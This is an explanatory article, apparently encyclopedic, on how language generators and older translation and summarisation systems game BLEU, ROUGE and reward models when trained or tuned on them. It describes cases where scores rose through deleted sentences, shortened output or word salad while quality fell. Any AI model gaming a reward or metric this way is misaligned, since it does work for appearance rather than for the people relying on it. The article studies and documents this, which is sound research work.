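# Gaming of automatic text metrics when language generators are trained with reinforcement learning

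## How a text metric becomes a training reward

Gaming of text metrics happens when a program that writes language, trained to maximise an automatic score, learns to score higher without writing better text. These programs summarise news articles, translate sentences, caption photographs or answer questions in a chat window. Their developers need to know whether each new version improves on the last, but human judges are too slow and expensive to consult every time. Since the early 2000s developers have therefore relied on automatic metrics, formulas that compare a program's output with text written by people and return a number within seconds. From 2015 on, researchers training neural networks to write also began to use those numbers as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Gaming has since become a concern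 in all four tasks, though the outcomes differ considerably between them.

### Writing one word at a time

A generator (reinforcement learning calls it a policy) is a neural network that produces text from left to right. At each step it takes in the input, say a news article, together with the words written so far, and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-word probabilities. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ words:

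$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Several methods turn the probabilities into a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same input can produce different texts. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one it completes. Keeping more partial texts takes more computation.

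Ordinary training works from references, meaning texts that people wrote for the same inputs. The training software feeds the network the opening words of a reference and adjusts the network's parameters so that the reference's next word becomes more probable. With a star to mark the words of the reference, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

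A reference word adds 0.69 to this loss if the network gave it probability 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it 0.05. This loss is usually called cross-entropy. Researchers call the procedure teacher forcing because the network always predicts the next word from the correct preceding words, whatever it would have written itself.

After training, the generator has no reference text and must predict each word from the words it has already produced. If one of those words is odd, the next prediction starts from a context unlike anything in training. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias and noted that errors accumulate as the text goes on. Earlier that year, Samy Bengio and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method replaces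 some of the correct preceding words with the network's own predictions during training, and does so more often as training proceeds. But the target at each position still comes from the reference, so the method can train the network to write nonsense. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk". The next target is the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the network to write "walk" a second time.

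Researchers also looked beyond imitation because they judged their systems by metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure something different from cross-entropy. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, add that an article has many acceptable summaries, with different wordings and sentence orders, while the cross-entropy loss measures only how well the model predicts the one in the reference. Ordinary training cannot minimise the metric's shortfall directly because it needs a derivative, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter moves slightly. A metric depends only on which words the model outputs. If the probability of "approved" rises from 0.40 to 0.41 while "rejected" stays at 0.50, greedy decoding still writes "rejected" and the score doesn't change. When "approved" overtakes "rejected", the score jumps. The derivative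 is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to decide how to adjust the parameters.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, a translation metric from IBM, is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). It measures closeness in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. With no limit on repetition, a candidate consisting of "the" eight times would get a perfect single-word precision if "the" occurred in a reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Papineni and colleagues already present clipping as a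 guard against cheating by repetition.

Precision alone also favours very short output, since a single safe word can match perfectly. Against this BLEU has a brevity penalty. With $c$ for the length of the candidate and $r$ for the length of the reference (the closest one, if there are several), the penalty $BP$ equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ when it is shorter. Candidates that run too long need no penalty of their own, because surplus words already lower the precisions. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times the penalty:

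$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. Standard BLEU adds up the matches and lengths across a whole test set before dividing, so strong sentences can offset weak ones. A training reward usually has to score one sentence at a time, and the same formula then gives zero to any sentence with no four-word sequence that matches the reference.

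In an early Chinese–English test, BLEU agreed closely with human ratings of three machine systems and two human translators. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who spoke only English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. Each correlation covers only five sets of translations, and BLEU was so new that the systems were very unlikely to have been built to raise it. The results are good grounds for ranking such systems by BLEU, but the agreement may not hold once a system is trained on the score.

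ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that candidate and reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Write $m$ for the number of matches, $c$ for the length of the candidate and $r$ for the length of the reference (for ROUGE-2, both lengths count word pairs). Precision is $m/c$ and recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, is $m/r$. Their harmonic mean is the F-score, which simplifies neatly:

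$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Lengthening a text never lowers its recall, but adding words that match nothing lowers its F-score, because the candidate's length is in the denominator.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023), a review of 2,834 papers, reports that the F-score is now the standard way to report ROUGE, but the score depends on many small choices in how it is computed. In Grusky's test on news summaries, stemming, which reduces "approved" and "approves" to one root before the count, added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1. Not splitting the summaries into sentences lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17 points. The five best systems on the same news data were on average about half a point apart on either measure. Only 5% of the papers listed their settings, and 76% of the ROUGE software citations across the reviewed papers were to packages that compute some scores incorrectly. When ROUGE is the training reward, the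 generator is therefore trained on the version that one particular program computes.

An invented example illustrates both metrics. The reference is the eight-word sentence "the council approved the new bridge on monday". Candidate A is "the council approved the bridge on monday", which omits only the word "new". Candidate B is "the council rejected the new bridge on monday", which means the opposite of the reference.

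| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 7 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Matching word pairs | 5 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Matching runs of three | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Matching runs of four | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.867 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.515 | 0.595 |
| ROUGE-1 (F) | 14/15 = 0.933 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| ROUGE-2 (F) | 10/13 = 0.769 | 10/14 = 0.714 |
| ROUGE-L (F) | 14/15 = 0.933 | 14/16 = 0.875 |

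For both candidates, the four precisions multiply to exactly one eighth, whose fourth root is 0.595. Only the brevity penalty separates them, and it puts the false sentence first. ROUGE ranks the false sentence second but still gives it 0.875. Over a whole test set, A's missing word would hardly matter, because other sentences would be longer than their references and offset it.

### From score to update

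The way round the missing derivative is to stop looking at a single output. The score of one text moves in jumps, but the average score over all the texts that the generator might write changes smoothly with their probabilities: make a good text slightly more probable and the average goes up slightly. The policy gradient is the rule that follows from this observation. In the form that Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the gradient of the average reward is

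$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The reward $r(y)$ only multiplies the gradient of the text's log-probability, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. The training software samples a text, scores it, and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to the score.

One sample gives a very noisy estimate, and BLEU and ROUGE are never negative, so this plain version gives a push upward even to poor samples. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ and multiply by $r(y) - b$ instead. Samples that score above the baseline then become more probable and samples below it less so. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show in three lines why the subtraction does no harm. The extra term averages to

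$$\mathbb{E}[\, b\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,] = b\, \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

since probabilities always sum to one. The baseline may be any number that does not depend on the sampled text. It leaves the average direction of the update alone, and a good choice makes single updates much less erratic.

Where should the number come from? Ranzato and colleagues trained a small linear predictor to estimate the coming reward from the network's internal state. Rennie and colleagues dropped the predictor and used the score of the generator's own greedy output, a method they call self-critical training. For every input the software produces two texts, a sample $y^s$ and a greedy one $\hat{y}$, scores both against the reference, and updates with

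$$\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla \log p(y^s \mid x)$$

Training raises a sample's probability only if the sample scores higher than the generator's current greedy output. This requires one extra pass through the network. Rennie and colleagues developed the method for image captioning, with the metric CIDEr as the reward, and Paulus and colleagues applied it to summarization with ROUGE.

The bridge sentences can serve for one update. Suppose that greedy decoding gives candidate B and that the sample happens to be candidate A. After "the council", let the generator give "rejected" a probability of 0.5, "approved" 0.4 and "debated" 0.1. Behind each probability stands a raw score, which the network exponentiates and rescales so that the results sum to one. The update changes the raw score of each word $w$ by

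$$\eta\, \big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \big(\mathbf{1}[w \text{ was sampled}] - p(w)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, here set to 10 to make the effect visible. (Real training uses far smaller steps and changes the parameters behind the raw scores, which are shared by all words and sentences.) With ROUGE-1 as the reward the difference is 0.933 − 0.875 = 0.058. The raw score of "approved" rises by 10 × 0.058 × 0.6 = 0.35, that of "rejected" falls by 0.29 and that of "debated" by 0.06. The new probabilities are 0.55 for "approved", 0.36 for "rejected" and 0.09 for "debated", and greedy decoding would now write "approved" at this point.

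With BLEU as the reward and nothing else changed, the difference is 0.515 − 0.595 = −0.079, so "approved" drops to 0.23 and "rejected" rises to 0.68. Changing the metric therefore reverses the update for the same sample. The credit is also coarse, because one multiplier applies to every word of the sample. Under ROUGE, the update that favours "approved" also favours leaving out "new".

### The 2015 experiments

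Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, were the first to successfully optimise test metrics with neural text generators across several tasks. Earlier attempts had used linear models or needed very many samples. The task was difficult because the search space is so large. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a generator that starts from random parameters will almost never sample a sentence with a useful score, and plain REINFORCE from a random start never converged in their trials.

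Their method, MIXER, starts with ordinary training on references, which narrows the network's choice of next word from 10,000 to roughly 50 plausible ones. It then applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of the sentence and uses cross-entropy for the rest. The part trained with reinforcement learning is extended backwards a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

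They tried MIXER on three tasks. The first was writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article, with about 179,000 training pairs and ROUGE-2 recall as the reward. The second was German–English translation of TED talk subtitles, with about 153,000 sentences, and the third was captioning about 80,000 photographs. The last two used BLEU as the reward. They compared MIXER with ordinary training, the scheduled mixing of references and predictions described above, and their own variant, which feeds a weighted blend of the most likely words back into the network. All scores are for greedy decoding on test data.

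| Task and metric | Ordinary training | Scheduled mixing | Blended feedback | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, and on two of them its greedy output also beat the other methods' beam search output. The table suggests that the two motives for the work, reducing exposure bias and training on the metric, mattered to different degrees in different tasks. Scheduled mixing addresses exposure bias without using the metric in training, and it accounts for 2.4 of the 3 points gained in translation. In headline writing it lowered the score, which improved only when the metric itself became the reward.

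The evidence consists of automatic scores and a handful of sample outputs, and the main scores come from the same metrics that served as rewards. In a side result, Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline generators with BLEU. The generator trained on ROUGE reached 5.80, below the 8.16 of ordinary training, while the one trained on BLEU reached 9.32. They took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test will use. The generator trained on ROUGE had gained three points on ROUGE but lost more than two on BLEU, although both metrics measure overlap. The generator trained on BLEU improved on both metrics, scoring 15.1 on ROUGE compared with 13.01 for ordinary training.

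### Reward models, KL penalties and gaming

BLEU and ROUGE need a reference for every input, and an open-ended question to a chat assistant seldom comes with one. A reward model fills the gap. It is a neural network that takes an input and an output and returns a single number, and developers train it on human choices: a person sees two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. With $y_w$ for the preferred output, $y_l$ for the other and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the usual loss is

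$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the preferred output scores one point higher than its rival, the model in effect assigns probability 0.73 to the human choice, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so their absolute level has no meaning. Once trained, the reward model replaces BLEU or ROUGE, and its score becomes the generator's reward.

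A KL penalty keeps the generator near the model from which reinforcement learning started. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the reward becomes

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the generator's own outputs. If a text has become ten times as probable as it was originally, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the reward for that text falls by 0.23. Training can still favor an unusual text if its score is high enough to outweigh this penalty.

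Gaming means raising a metric's score without raising the quality that the score stands for. It doesn't require intention, because the policy gradient makes high-scoring samples more probable regardless of why they scored high. Paulus and colleagues warned that scores on metrics such as ROUGE can rise without the text becoming more readable or more relevant. Because the training score rises whether the policy is gaming the metric or improving, researchers need a held-out metric to tell the two apart. This can be a second measure or a panel of human raters, as long as it played no part in the training.

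## Systems tuned to BLEU and ROUGE before reinforcement learning

Developers were tuning language systems to metrics more than ten years before Ranzato and colleagues trained a neural generator on BLEU. Developers of statistical translation systems in the 2000s searched for the model weights that gave the highest BLEU score. Neubig and Watanabe's *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* surveys twelve years of such methods and calls this kind of optimisation a fundamental part of virtually all modern statistical systems. Like reinforcement learning, the search could raise a score without improving the translations. But it usually adjusted only a dozen or so weights, and its best-documented failures concern output length.

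### Minimum error rate training

A statistical translation system assembles each output sentence from a stock of phrase pairs that it has extracted from existing translations. There are usually very many ways to do this, so the system computes several numbers, called features, for every candidate. One feature is the log-probability that the phrases correspond to the source, and another is the log-probability that the result is a normal English sentence. Others count the words or measure how far phrases have moved. The system multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a source sentence $f$ and a candidate $e$, with features $h_m$ and weights $\lambda_m$:

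$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, h_m(e, f)$$

The system outputs the candidate with the highest total. The earliest systems gave the translation model and the language model equal weight. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, chose the weights that gave the best score on the evaluation metric. His procedure, known as MERT, was the standard for years.

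MERT needs a tuning set of sentences with reference translations, kept separate from the rest of the training data. The system translates the tuning set with its current weights and saves a list of its best candidates, often a thousand, for each sentence. A search program then looks for weights that would have put high-BLEU candidates at the top of those lists. The new weights may favour candidates that were not on any list, so the system translates the tuning set again, adds the new candidates to the lists, and repeats the search.

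Because BLEU has no useful derivative, MERT adjusts the weights along one direction at a time, for example by varying a single weight and holding the others fixed. Each candidate's score then changes linearly, so the highest-scoring candidate can change only where two candidates' scores cross.

Suppose that the moving weight $\lambda$ multiplies the word count and that a tuning sentence has three candidates, of five, seven and ten words. Their other features add up to −5, −6 and −9, so their scores are −5 + 5λ, −6 + 7λ and −9 + 10λ. The five-word candidate wins when λ is below 0.5, the seven-word candidate between 0.5 and 1, and the ten-word candidate above 1. If the winner for a second sentence changes at 0.7, the two sentences divide the line into four stretches. The output, and therefore BLEU, stays the same within each stretch, so four BLEU calculations cover every value of λ. The program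 keeps the best stretch before it tries another direction. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, call the complete step function the error surface.

Each line search finds the best point on its line, but a series of them can still get stuck far from the best weights overall, so developers restart the search from random points. The method can only change which of the available candidates ranks first; it can't add new phrases to the system. Still, as the example shows, changing a single weight can make all the output longer or shorter.

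### How much BLEU leaves open

How many bad translations share a BLEU score with a decent one? In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, worked out a lower bound. BLEU counts matching runs of words but ignores where in the sentence they stand. Wherever two neighbouring words of a candidate do not form a pair that occurs in a reference, one can cut the sentence and rearrange the pieces without losing a match. A candidate of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k - b$ such pieces, and they can stand in

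$$(k - b)!$$

different orders. One real output, about a prisoner's flight to Miami, has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs. That leaves 8 pieces and 40,320 orders, nearly all of them gibberish. For some sentences from one of the highest-scoring systems of 2005 the number exceeded $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing are also free to vary, and Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would do as well as the words the system had chosen.

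Someone could construct these sentences, but a translation system whose score includes a language model would seldom produce them, because scrambled word order has a low probability. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore also looked for failures in real evaluations and found two.

In the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute, human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. Across seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much of the meaning each translation kept, and 87% when that entry was left out. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, so its sentences were fluent but worded differently from the references. The other six entries came from statistical systems of one type, and most had used minimum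 error rate training (MERT) to tune to BLEU.

In the second test, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a translation program built from hand-written rules, with statistical systems for French and English. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

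In both cases the BLEU score was too low for a system that had not been built around n-grams. That is a serious fault in a metric for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that tuning had made the statistical systems worse, and Callison-Burch and colleagues didn't conclude that it had. They argued against using BLEU to compare very different systems but accepted it for tracking changes to one system and for tuning feature weights, at least until a better metric came along.

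### Trading length between sentences

Comparisons within one system also had problems. In 2008 Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, described three cases from their own work in which BLEU rose for questionable or absurd reasons. All three are possible because BLEU adds up the lengths of all the sentences before it applies the brevity penalty, so surplus words in one sentence can make up for missing words in another.

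In the first case, a statistical test swaps sentences from one system into the output of another, one at a time, and checks whether the total BLEU score goes up. Chiang and colleagues applied it to two versions of a system. One scored 29.6 BLEU with output slightly longer than the references, and the other scored 29.3 with output slightly shorter. The test found each version significantly better than the other.

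They then tuned one Arabic–English system on newswire, another on weblogs and a third on a mixture. Each specialised system beat the mixed one on its own genre, by 3.2 BLEU points for newswire and 0.5 for weblogs. But when the two genres were scored together, the mixed system got 31.5 and the specialised systems 30.4. The mixed system's output was 14% longer than the reference on newswire, where its words often matched the reference, and 13% shorter on weblogs, where they seldom did, so its total length was nearly right.

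The third case is closest to gaming by a trained generator. Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese–English system rules for deleting source words, and used tuning on BLEU to set how freely the system applied them. For comparison, they built a version that could delete only whole sentences. They scored the results with standard BLEU, corrected BLEU and METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms and measures how much of the reference the translation covers.

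| Test set | No deletion | Word deletion | Sentence deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| BLEU | 39.3 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| BLEU with strict brevity penalty | 36.9 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| METEOR | 59.2 | 57.9 | 57.2 |

Word deletion raised BLEU significantly. Some of the gain may be real, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart and the number of matching n-grams also rose. Sentence deletion can't be justified in this way, yet it removed about a twelfth of the text without significantly lowering BLEU.

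The strict brevity penalty in the third row caps every sentence at the length of its reference before adding up. With $c_i$ and $r_i$ for the candidate and reference lengths of sentence $i$, it replaces the ratio of total lengths by

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)}{\sum_i r_i}$$

so that an overlong sentence can no longer make up for a short one. When Chiang and colleagues tuned the system again with this version, it deleted no sentences at all on the test set. The organisers of a Chinese evaluation campaign adopted the stricter formula, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) report in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*.

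The revised metric also agreed better with human rankings of systems from a 2007 workshop, with an average correlation of 0.72 against 0.67 for BLEU. Chiang and colleagues advised caution about these figures because of a test with another metric they had designed, which had an adjustable penalty for superfluous words. When they turned the penalty into a reward, so that padding raised the score without limit, the correlation rose to 0.79. They attributed this to the small number of systems in the sample, and proposed adding a few dummy systems with very short or very long output to such data. A metric can agree well with human judges on existing systems and still be a very bad training target if none of those systems does what the metric wrongly rewards.

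### Short translations and "monsters"

MERT works for a handful of weights, but by about 2010 some developers wanted systems with thousands of features. Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) became a popular replacement. For every tuning sentence, PRO samples 5,000 pairs of candidates, drops pairs whose scores are close, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest score differences. It then trains a classifier to rank the higher-scoring candidate of each pair first, and the classifier's weights become the system's weights.

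PRO has to score single sentences, for which plain BLEU is often zero. It therefore uses BLEU+1, which adds one to both the matching and total n-gram counts in each precision. Systems tuned this way produced translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced much of the problem to adding one to the match count. The extra match implies a reference that is one word longer, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length.

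The bridge sentences from the previous section show the effect. Candidate A omits "new", which makes it one word shorter than the eight-word reference. Candidate B matches the reference's length but says "rejected" instead of "approved".

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Precisions in BLEU | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Precisions in BLEU+1 | 8/8, 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 3/6 |
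| Geometric mean | 0.691 | 0.661 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.867 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.515 | 0.595 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.599 | 0.661 |

Under BLEU the two candidates have equal precisions, and the shorter one scores 13% lower. Under BLEU+1 it scores only 9% lower, because the extra match raises precision more for the candidate with fewer n-grams and fewer matches, especially for four-word runs, where 1/4 becomes 2/5. The shorter candidate happens to be the truer sentence here, but the scores would be the same if it were the worse one. Nakov and colleagues proposed also adding one to the reference length in the brevity penalty, which widens the gap to 11% in this example.

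They found that scoring sentences separately was another cause of short output. For example, if two references have eight words each and their candidates have nine and seven, the total lengths match, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty when it scores the pair together. When it scores each sentence separately, the short candidate receives the full penalty, while the long one gains nothing from its extra word, which will probably also lower its precision. If every sentence stays at or just below the length of its reference, the output as a whole ends up shorter than the references.

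To find out whether the score or the algorithm caused the problem, Nakov and colleagues swapped the scores used by two algorithms, PRO and MIRA. They gave PRO a version of BLEU that pools counts over many sentences, and gave BLEU+1 to MIRA, which normally uses pooled counts. The table shows output length as a share of reference length on the tuning data for Arabic–English translation.

| Tuning method and score | NIST texts | TED talks | TED talks, tuning and test sets exchanged |
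|---|---|---|---|
| MERT, BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |
| MIRA, pooled BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| PRO, BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, pooled BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |

Output length depends on which version of BLEU is used for tuning. Systems tuned with PRO produce text of the right length with pooled BLEU. With BLEU+1, both PRO and MIRA lead to output that is too short, but the shortfall is smaller with MIRA, so part of the bias probably comes from the way PRO selects pairs of candidate translations.

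In the last column, PRO also reached a higher average sentence-level score than MERT on the tuning data (31.35 against 30.94) but a lower BLEU score over the whole set (26.08 against 26.33). The score PRO was built to optimize differed slightly from the one the developers wanted to raise. Adding one to the reference length brought the output to 99% of the right length and gained 0.65 BLEU points on the test set, but only 0.20 and 0.04 points on the other two. Another remedy turned the penalty into a bonus for long sentences. It helped on the NIST texts, but on the TED talks it made the output too long and lowered BLEU by up to 0.7 points. All of this evidence consists of BLEU scores and lengths, so we can't tell from it how much a human reader would have minded.

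A year later, in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzman and Vogel, 2013), the same researchers reported a much larger failure, which they found while tuning on long sentences. The monsters are candidates that are far too long and have very low BLEU+1 scores. PRO keeps the pairs with the largest score differences, and a monster's score differs greatly from that of almost any other candidate. Because PRO also keeps the candidates from earlier rounds, it can select the same monsters repeatedly. The classifier is then trained to tell normal sentences from absurd ones, which is poor training for choosing between two normal sentences. BLEU on the test set fell by three points.

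In 2012, Nakov and colleagues suspected that overlong candidates would teach the classifier to prefer short output. In slides from 2015, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel warned instead of pathologically long translations, so the error can go either way. Their remedies included cut-offs for length and score, filters for outliers, and accepting pairs at random instead of by the size of the difference. These overlong "monsters" are a training failure rather than gaming, because the metric fell along with quality and anyone who checked the test score could see the problem.

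### Summaries chosen for ROUGE

Developers also tuned summarisation systems to automatic metrics, though on a smaller scale. Many summarisers of the 2000s copied whole sentences from the source documents, and their developers could tune the selection rules to ROUGE. In a comment on hal's blog post *More complaining about automatic evaluation* (2008), a researcher who signed as Nitin described his team's entry for the 2007 round of DUC, a yearly competition for summarisation systems. The team had used a general-purpose optimiser to set the feature weights, training the system to pick at each step the sentence that would most increase the summary's ROUGE score. The entry ranked in the top ten on all three ROUGE measures but 27th out of 30 on non-redundancy, which measures how well a summary avoids repeating itself.

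This is a single entry, reported informally, and nobody tested the same system without the ROUGE tuning, so its output may have been repetitive for other reasons. But it is an early example of a held-out measure that gave very different results from the metric used in training.

Jonas Sjöbergh's *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool* (2007) describes a program built to fool ROUGE. The program records which words follow which in the source text, then uses these statistics to build a summary greedily, one word at a time. The summaries got high ROUGE scores, although human readers would not have considered them good. A neural generator can also produce word salad, because it too picks one word at a time. A system that copies whole sentences can repeat itself but can't produce word salad, because a person wrote every sentence it copies.

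### Why developers kept tuning to BLEU

BLEU's many flaws suggested that a better metric would make a better tuning target, and Och had expected improved metrics to lead directly to improved translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They used MERT to tune a Chinese–English system with 14 weights and an Arabic–English system with 16, each time to a different metric, and scored every result on all the other metrics. The metrics included METEOR and TERp, both of which had matched human judgments better than BLEU in earlier studies. TERp counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, allowing for synonyms and paraphrases.

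Systems generally scored best on the type of metric they were tuned to. Those tuned to BLEU or the similar metric NIST also scored well on other types, but those tuned to edit counts or standard METEOR often scored badly on them. On Chinese, a system tuned to TERp, which counts edits, scored 28.3 on BLEU, compared with 31.8 for one tuned to BLEU.

Cer and colleagues then asked online workers to compare pairs of translations, collecting three judgements on each of 200 sentences per comparison. For Chinese, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one in 57.5% of cases. For Arabic, in 62% of cases they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to a version of METEOR that had been fitted to human rankings. Many other comparisons were close to even, including BLEU against TERp for Arabic.

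TERp did poorly partly because tuning to it was unstable. Over five runs from different random starting points, the BLEU scores of TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, against 0.3 for BLEU-tuned ones, so another run might have given the judges a noticeably different system. Cer and colleagues also suspect that the translation systems lacked the features to exploit what the newer metrics could measure. A metric's agreement with human judges did not predict how well it would work as a tuning target. The experiment didn't include an untuned system, so it doesn't show how much tuning helped in absolute terms. But human preferences and other metrics both support the narrower view that BLEU was the best target available for systems of this kind.

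Researchers had been tuning to BLEU for eight years by 2011, when the main yearly translation workshop tested different metrics as tuning targets. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 metrics in the usual way, by their agreement with human rankings of existing systems. It also reported a pilot in which participants tuned one fixed system to different metrics. Entry was by invitation because the task was the first of its kind and the organisers expected problems (WMT11, *Invitation-only Task*, 2011).

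### Three meanings of overfitting

People use the word overfitting for several of these failures, although the remedies differ.

A system overfits its tuning sentences, in the ordinary sense, when its weights suit peculiarities of those sentences and do less well on others. Nakov and colleagues describe two NIST test sets with source-to-reference length ratios of 1.248 and 1.183. A system tuned on one wrote translations that were too long for the other. Cer and colleagues also found that rewarding runs of five or six words gave the best scores on the tuning data but not on the test data. For Chinese, though, the best system on the test data led by only 0.14 BLEU points, which is within the variation between runs. A system with about 15 weights has little room for this kind of overfitting, and scoring new sentences with the same metric is enough to detect it.

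Testing on new sentences does not reveal that a system has fitted the errors of its metric. Chiang and colleagues' word-deletion rules raised BLEU by 0.9 points on the development data and 0.8 on the test data, so by the usual standard the rules generalised very well. But METEOR fell by 1.3 points. Gaming is overfitting of this sort, and only a metric held out from tuning can reveal it. A second metric is a weaker check if it shares the first one's faults. For example, GTM, another overlap measure that Chiang and colleagues tried, also rose with word deletion.

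A whole research field can also overfit, even if no single system has been tuned on the test data, because researchers try many methods, publish those that raise the usual score on the usual test, and drop the rest. Callison-Burch and colleagues complained in 2006 that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on BLEU alone, often without showing a single translated sentence. They listed work on word meanings and syntax that had failed to raise BLEU but might deserve re-evaluation by human judges. They did not measure how much was lost this way, so the extent is hard to say. Testing on new sentences would reveal methods that had succeeded by luck on the old ones, but it would not recover good methods that BLEU had wrongly filtered out. In summarisation, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues later warned in *Neural Text Summarization* that automatically collected datasets may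 contain noise that harms both training and evaluation. Years of competition on one dataset may therefore partly favour methods that fit its noise.

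## Summarisation models trained on ROUGE

In 2017, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a neural summariser on ROUGE and asked people to rate the summaries. Of the three versions they compared, the one trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but readers rated its summaries by far the least readable.

### Three versions of one summariser

Paulus and colleagues set out to reduce repetition. Neural summarisers had mostly worked on very short texts, and they often repeated phrases in longer summaries. The researchers changed the network so that it pays less attention to parts of the article it has already used and can look back at the words it has written. It can also copy a word straight from the article, which helps with rare names.

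Their main data came from CNN and the Daily Mail, which publish a few bullet points with their articles. These bullet points served as the reference summary. The dataset had 287,113 articles for training, 13,368 for development and 11,490 for testing. The researchers cut articles to 800 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and summaries to 100, which left an average of 632 tokens per article and 53 per summary.

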